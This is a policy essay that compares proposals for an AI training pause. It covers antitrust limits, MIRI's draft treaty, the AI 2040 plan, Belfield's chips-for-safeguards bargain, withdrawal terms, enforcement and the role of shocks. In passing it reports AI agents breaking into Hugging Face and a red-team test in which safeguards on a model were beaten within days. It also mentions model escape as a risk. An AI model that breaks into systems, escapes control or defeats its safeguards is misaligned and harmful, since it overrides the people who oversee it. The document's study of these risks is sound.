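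Support for a limit can still be valuable when the motives behind it are mixed. Maxwell and Briscoe credit much of the Montreal Protocol to a coalition of "the green and the greedy". The motive matters more for how long the support will last. A company that backs a limit because it is ahead may oppose it after falling behind, and competition had already led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause.

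### Whether antitrust law prevents a joint pause

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could agree among themselves to stop training larger models for six months, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits.

If firms' agreements to limit their capabilities are challenged under antitrust law, good intentions are unlikely to be an adequate defence. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Officials also have reason to suspect such agreements. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit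 accusing them of agreeing to delay pollution-control devices.

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Companies have other options that carry less legal risk. Each can pause on its own or copy another's policy without an agreement, though private talks beforehand would look suspicious. They can lobby together for a law that binds them all. They can also share safety research, as the CFC producers did in 1987 and 1988, when they pooled their toxicity tests while competing fiercely to sell substitutes.

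The government could remove most of the remaining antitrust risk. If a federal law required a pause, the companies would not need to agree on one among themselves. Congress could also exempt a narrow safety agreement from the Sherman Act. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants some protection from antitrust claims. Using it for a training pause would be unusual, and a president who opposes strong rules on AI has little reason to try.

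## Terms on which a leading AI state might sign

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of an AI pause on 8 September 2026. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, quoted him in an article urging the administration to find out whether Beijing might cooperate. Taken literally, Bessent's objection would no longer apply if an agreement reliably bound China. But Washington could still refuse because of what it would have to give up, and the published proposals differ greatly on that.

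### An equal ceiling on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would ban all training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the upper limit allows. People could keep using existing models. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries.

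A fixed compute ceiling alone would not hold back progress for long. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A training run at the ceiling would therefore match what a run ten times its size can do today after about two years at the slowest rate, or seven months at the fastest. For this reason, the draft treaty also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence.

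Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies would keep their best current models and still have far more chips to run them on. But they could no longer use those chips to train better models, which is how they stay ahead. They would also have to write off much of what they have spent on future training.

China would escape a race against a rival with several times as much computing power and get an equal seat on the council. It would also lose its chance to catch up, because its developers could not train models that match the American ones already in use. Each government could therefore conclude that the ceiling favours the other.

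A leading AI state is unlikely to sign the draft treaty for the sake of its competitive position. The treaty makes sense mainly to a government that considers superintelligence a serious threat to its own survival. The proposal argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and it acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

### A pause after years of growth

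The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that supplied Gan's baseline figures, published its own plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The plan is a detailed scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short article on a technology site, summarizes the plan's main terms. The two governments would control the supply of chips and track 98.5% of them at audited sites. AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s. In the middle of the decade, when models reached the level of human geniuses, both countries would pause so researchers could work on making them safe. They would then deploy millions of these systems. The plan allows one or two years to develop the verification technology and assumes about ten years remain before someone could build computing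 power that nobody can track.

An American president could sign this much more easily than the equal ceiling, because companies could keep growing for years. The president who signed would probably not have to enforce the pause, since Americans will elect presidents in 2028 and 2032. Early on, the United States would mainly give up secrecy. Chinese auditors would learn where its chips are and something about how it uses them, and China could use that knowledge to catch up.

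China could keep growing too, and it would be less exposed to a surprise American advance. Whether it signed would probably depend on how the agreement divided new chips. If the division preserved today's ratio, China would be giving up hope of equality with the United States.

The late pause is a weakness as well as an attraction, because both countries would by then have very powerful models and so a great deal to gain from cheating. Tracking 98.5% of chips might also not be enough. Suppose the two countries had 20 million chips between them, each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. The untracked 1.5% would be 300,000 chips, and an owner with all of them in one place could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about ten days. Inspectors would need to know how many hidden chips there were and whether anyone could use them together.

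Readers of the announcement on the forum LessWrong discussed a different gap, the possibility that researchers would discover a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. One reader feared that researchers would publish such a method, so he wanted to restrict what they may publish and to have Chinese officials sit in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another asked how a deal could survive the discovery, since both governments would know the method and could use it in secret. One co-author of the plan was open to stricter rules but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

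### A bargain that keeps the leaders ahead

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes a much gentler bargain for the United States in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would set safety standards for frontier AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", his equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met those standards. A country that refused would struggle to rely on the chips it already had, because chips become outdated within a few years.

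The United States and its allies would also build frontier models together. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the United States gets first access. The American government would make the main decisions after consulting its partners, and the computers would be in the United States. Allies would bring money, engineers and electricity, as well as the Dutch and Taiwanese companies that the chip industry depends on. They would have some bargaining power because they could threaten to build a rival project, though a real break would be dangerous for those in East Asia, which rely on American protection.

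The United States would give up little under these terms. Its companies would need approval for their largest training runs, and its allies would share the benefits. It could still refuse, because the Trump administration rejects international control of AI and may not want to share its best models.

China would have much less reason to join. Belfield expects the agency to start without China because of general rivalry, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. He calls a joint American–Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". But he argues that his agreement would treat China better than the current chip controls do, because China could regain access to the best chips by meeting the standards.

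The value of that offer depends on how much China needs foreign chips. In November 2026 few Chinese buyers were ordering even the Nvidia chips they could get with a licence, and Beijing wants its own industry to replace them. The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is also loose. The Soviet Union helped to enforce that treaty, whereas China, if left out of this agreement, could sell chips and models to everyone else the agreement excluded. Without China, the agreement would look more like CoCom, the committee through which Western countries kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc.

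| | Equal ceiling | Plan A | Chips in return for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the United States gives up** | The use of its extra chips to train better models | Secrecy at first, then further progress during a pause | Some of its companies' freedom, and a share of the benefits |
| **What it gets** | A worldwide halt, if the parties can enforce it | Years of growth, then time for safety research | First place, and control over who can buy chips |
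| **China's main reason to sign** | The American advantage in compute matters much less | It keeps growing and faces less risk of surprise | Access to the best chips |
| **China's main reason to refuse** | It stays behind existing American models | Audits, and perhaps a fixed share of chips | It would have to accept American leadership |

### When the limits would end

Any government that signed would want to know how long the limits would last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight treaties and regimes, including START, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement and the ozone treaties. None of them names conditions that, once met, would end it altogether. Some could end in other ways. START was due to expire after 15 years, and one party's notice could end the Washington Naval Treaty for everyone, but neither rule depended on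 whether the danger had passed.

A treaty against germ weapons can last forever because nobody loses much by it. A permanent limit on AI might cost the world new medicines and faster economic growth, so Finke wants the parties to raise the limit in steps as AI becomes safer. It would be difficult to agree on what counts as safer. A fixed date for raising the limit is easy to check, but AI might not be safer by then, and companies would spend the final months preparing to race again. A low number of accidents would be weak evidence of safety because the limit would have kept the most dangerous models from being built. Someone who wanted the limit to stay could also cause accidents deliberately.

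Technical tests have problems too. Finke describes one in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get forbidden answers from a protected model, and none got answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a version of the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

He therefore recommends that the limits run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. All parties would have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer and left the restrictions to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would put the restrictions first because AI develops much faster.

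The default in this plan favours whoever wants to leave. A government that wanted to race again would only have to reject every proposal until the five years were up. If the limits instead continued until everyone agreed to lift them, any country that liked the freeze could keep it indefinitely. The United States would probably insist on a fixed term, since it has the most to gain from resuming.

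### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and six under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He argues that if a country outside the agreement buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them, members should be free to train larger models before it overtakes them. He chose four months because one company finished a frontier data centre in about that time, although the fastest planned construction of a very large site takes 12 months.

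This works only if the members discover the project immediately. If they discover it after two months and give notice that day, they are free in month six. That leaves six months to spare if construction takes 12 months, but if it takes four, the newcomer has already been training for two months. Members with idle data centres could still catch up quickly, but the margin is small, and Finke notes that construction may get faster.

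A shorter notice period would help against outsiders but weaken the promise that the United States and China make to each other. Four months seems long enough between those two countries. Notice is public, so the other side can start preparing the same day, and a leader that restarts at the same time as its rival keeps its lead. The greater danger is that a government prepares in secret and gives notice only when it is ready. A longer notice period would not prevent that unless inspectors were still at work.

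Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. That seems unrealistic. American presidents have used such clauses three times this century to leave arms control treaties, and the Senate would be unlikely to approve a treaty on such an important technology without one. Finke also gives high priority to preserving sovereignty, because a government that cannot leave legally may break the rules instead.

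### Punishing a violation

Sanctions work best against a country that has something to lose. The United States already denies China its best AI chips, so it could not threaten to cut them off if China broke a treaty. Belfield's bargain would restore this threat by first giving China access to the chips again. The Security Council could not order sanctions against either country, since both could veto them. Finke concludes that without stronger tools, a country's main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation.

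The draft treaty goes further and allows members to disrupt a forbidden project if necessary. Sabotage might stop a small country, but an attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a war. Barnett, who also helped write the draft, expects that leaders frightened enough to limit their own AI would be frightened enough to punish others. But the European democracies of the 1930s had limited their own navies and still did little about German violations, which is a reason not to rely on this.

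Shared control of chips would make cheating much easier to punish. In one version that Belfield describes, chips would begin a very large training run only after every party had approved it with a digital signature. In another, each chip would slow down or stop unless another party regularly renewed its certificate. A government could then respond to cheating within hours and with little harm to itself.

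The two versions require very different amounts of trust. A veto over large training runs would not interrupt ordinary services, but renewable certificates would let a foreign government switch off computers that hospitals and banks depend on. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept that. Neither version would cover chips already in use unless engineers found a way to add locks to them, and China would have to build the locks into the chips it makes itself.

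### When a third country catches up

An agreement between the United States and China alone would delay other competitors for only a limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

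They could try to stop it from getting chips. Belfield points out that between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the products on the nuclear suppliers' control list, while many steps in chip production depend on only one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries. But China would have to withhold its own chips too, and Barnett warns that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing fast.

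The treaty should say what happens if denial fails and a third AI power rises, because a party might struggle to leave under general international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks the rise of a third AI power could qualify, but so many people have now foreseen it that a government would find this hard to argue.

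The naval treaties of the 1930s included an escalator clause, which let the parties exceed their limits if a country outside the treaty built ships that threatened them. In 1938, after Japan had left the system and refused to say what it was building, Britain, France and the United States raised their limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let Washington and Beijing respond to a threatening newcomer by raising their ceiling together instead of leaving the treaty. They would still be racing the newcomer, but inspections under the treaty would continue.

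### Promising not to use a lead

A leader that keeps its advantage under an agreement also has to convince others that it will not use that advantage to crush them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could do this if it expected AI to give it overwhelming power. Patell and Guest are not sure such power is possible. But a rival that believed it was coming and feared for its own survival might attack first, and the United States has an interest in preventing that.

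An aggressive government would make the same promises as a peaceful one, since both want to avoid an attack while they are still vulnerable. Patell and Guest use a simple game to show which signals could help distinguish them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aggressive government would gain 100 by crushing its rivals. If the penalty for breaking its promise were 30, its net gain would still be 70. The promise becomes believable only when the penalty exceeds 100.

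Money spent in advance to prove good intentions does not help in this game. A government that has spent 120 on looking peaceful has lost the money whatever it does next, so it still gains 100 by attacking. Only costs that depend on what it does later can change its choice.

Overwhelming power would also weaken most of those deterrents to breaking the promise. Other countries could not punish the United States if it no longer needed them, and a sum that looks huge today might look trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. The president who makes the promise may also be out of office when it must be kept, or may change his mind once he has the power.

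A rival's uncertainty makes the problem easier. Suppose China rated the harm from a war now at 40 and the harm from domination by the United States at 100. China would then gain by attacking only if it put the chance of domination above 40%. If China were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and 70% sure that the United States would abuse it, China would attack. But if China were only 70% sure that such power was possible and 70% sure that the United States would get it first, the chance of domination would fall to about 34%, and China would wait. In that case even modest reassurance could matter.

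Patell and Guest suggest measures the United States could take soon. Developers could train their models to respect other countries' sovereignty, although anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo such training. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, including a covert one. This requirement would need careful wording. One failed bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI systems might meet neither condition.

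Stronger measures would put something valuable at risk. The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a country with overwhelming power might take them back. Another possible measure is weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. Rivals would have to check that these weapons made up most of the American arsenal, and that nobody could make the weapons falsely detect an attack.

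A penalty could also take effect automatically. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had such a rule, called snapback. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect the violator. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. An American version might lock important military data centres after a first strike. Patell and Guest concede that the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

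Their analysis helps to compare the three proposals. An equal ceiling, if everyone kept it, would stop any country from gaining overwhelming power through AI, so nobody would have to promise not to abuse that power. Belfield's bargain would badly need such a promise because it would leave the United States in front. That makes it the easiest of the three for the United States to sign but the hardest for its rival to trust. Belfield hopes that allies inside the project would make it harder to organise a surprise attack in secret. This safeguard is weaker than a penalty, but Washington might accept it.

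### The cost of waiting

Barnett argues that a leading state that doubts the danger will eventually lose the option to wait and sign later. He lists 15 developments that would make it harder for governments to restrain AI and judges how far each could be reversed.

| How reversible | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods, entirely new kinds of AI, and the creation, release or escape of a catastrophically dangerous model |
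| Difficult | Chips too widespread to track, more chip factories, training spread over many small sites, failed limits on research, economic dependence on AI, a more divided world |
| Reversible | Tampering with monitoring equipment, company lobbying, refusal of inspections, unwillingness to punish violations |

On this account, political obstacles can fade, but many technical obstacles are permanent. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a handful to run it. The largest freely downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that trained a dangerous model and then deleted it could not prove to rivals that no copy remained. Inspectors would have to watch every small group of chips that could run the model, instead of a few hundred large data centres.

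These ratings are Barnett's own judgment, and he works for an institute that wants a halt. Some evidence suggests that delay could instead make a treaty easier to check over the next year or two. A few American companies still own most AI chips, and the equipment for monitoring those chips is immature and should improve with work. Plan A relies on this, since it allows time to develop verification and assumes that chips will stay trackable for several years afterwards.

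Barnett also says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, which he takes as a reason to act early. A sceptic could reply that this argument would have justified a halt at any time in the past decade, because it doesn't specify a date. But his immediate recommendations are much less demanding than a halt. He wants governments to track existing chips, require location-reporting features in new ones, fund monitoring technology, make developers report dangerous capabilities, and begin exchanging information with rivals.

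Washington wants several of these things anyway to enforce its export controls. He supports the controls because they keep chip production concentrated, but they also complicate his plan by driving China to build its own factories and making it less willing to cooperate.

### Whether leaders sign only after a disaster

Many people doubt that arguments about closing windows of opportunity will move a government. They expect leaders to accept serious limits only after a catastrophe or a near miss. Finke gives this view some support. He thinks fear of nuclear war persuaded states to accept inspections they would otherwise have found intolerable, and he quotes President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in such a war.

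| Shock | What followed |
|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | The Baruch Plan, which failed |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | A hotline and a partial test ban within a year; no cap on long-range missiles until 1972 |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | An agreement to halve CFC production in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | A treaty on reporting nuclear accidents within five months |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |
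| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | An American–Chinese incident channel, but no cap |

The ozone treaties are the best evidence for the theory. Governments signed the Vienna Convention, which contained no limits, in March 1985. British scientists reported the ozone hole two months later, and most of the same governments agreed to binding limits in 1987. DuPont's commercial interests also changed in those years, so the shock of the discovery was not the only cause.

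The Cuban crisis supports it less well than Finke suggests. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted much more modest measures soon after the crisis, and did not let inspectors check their own missiles until the treaty of 1987, 25 years after the crisis.

A shock can also make a leader want fewer limits. President Bush had hoped to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty even before the attacks of 2001, and the attacks helped him justify leaving. Finke quotes his complaint that the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". An AI disaster that looked like a foreign attack could persuade the US government to build faster.

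Leaders do not always need a disaster before they sign limits, either. The limits on battleships in 1922, missile defences in 1972 and warheads in 2010 did not follow a fresh scare about those weapons. Cost and rough equality explain them better. A shock does seem to speed up agreements on communication and reporting, which require leaders to give up little. The events of 2026 fit this pattern so far. Bessent rejected a pause about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and later that month the two governments announced a channel for reporting incidents.

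If Barnett is right about the window and the pessimists are right about shocks, the outcome depends on whether a shock comes before the window closes. Suppose that every year there is a 10% chance of a shock severe enough to make leaders sign and mild enough to survive, and a 10% chance that restraint becomes impossible. The shock then comes first about half the time. If cheap preparations cut the second risk to 5%, the shock comes first about two thirds of the time. These numbers are invented, but by the same reasoning a government unwilling to sign today could still gain by tracking chips and testing inspection methods.

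Preparation would also help with the terms themselves. The draft treaty is partly meant to give leaders a ready text if they suddenly want one. Finke proposes asking American and Chinese experts which dangers worry them most and what would reduce them, though he expects contradictory answers at first. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes joint research as groundwork for later agreements but warns that it cannot replace them. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends a deliberately modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Such work would not bind either government, but negotiators who already agreed on how to measure a danger could move much faster after a shock.
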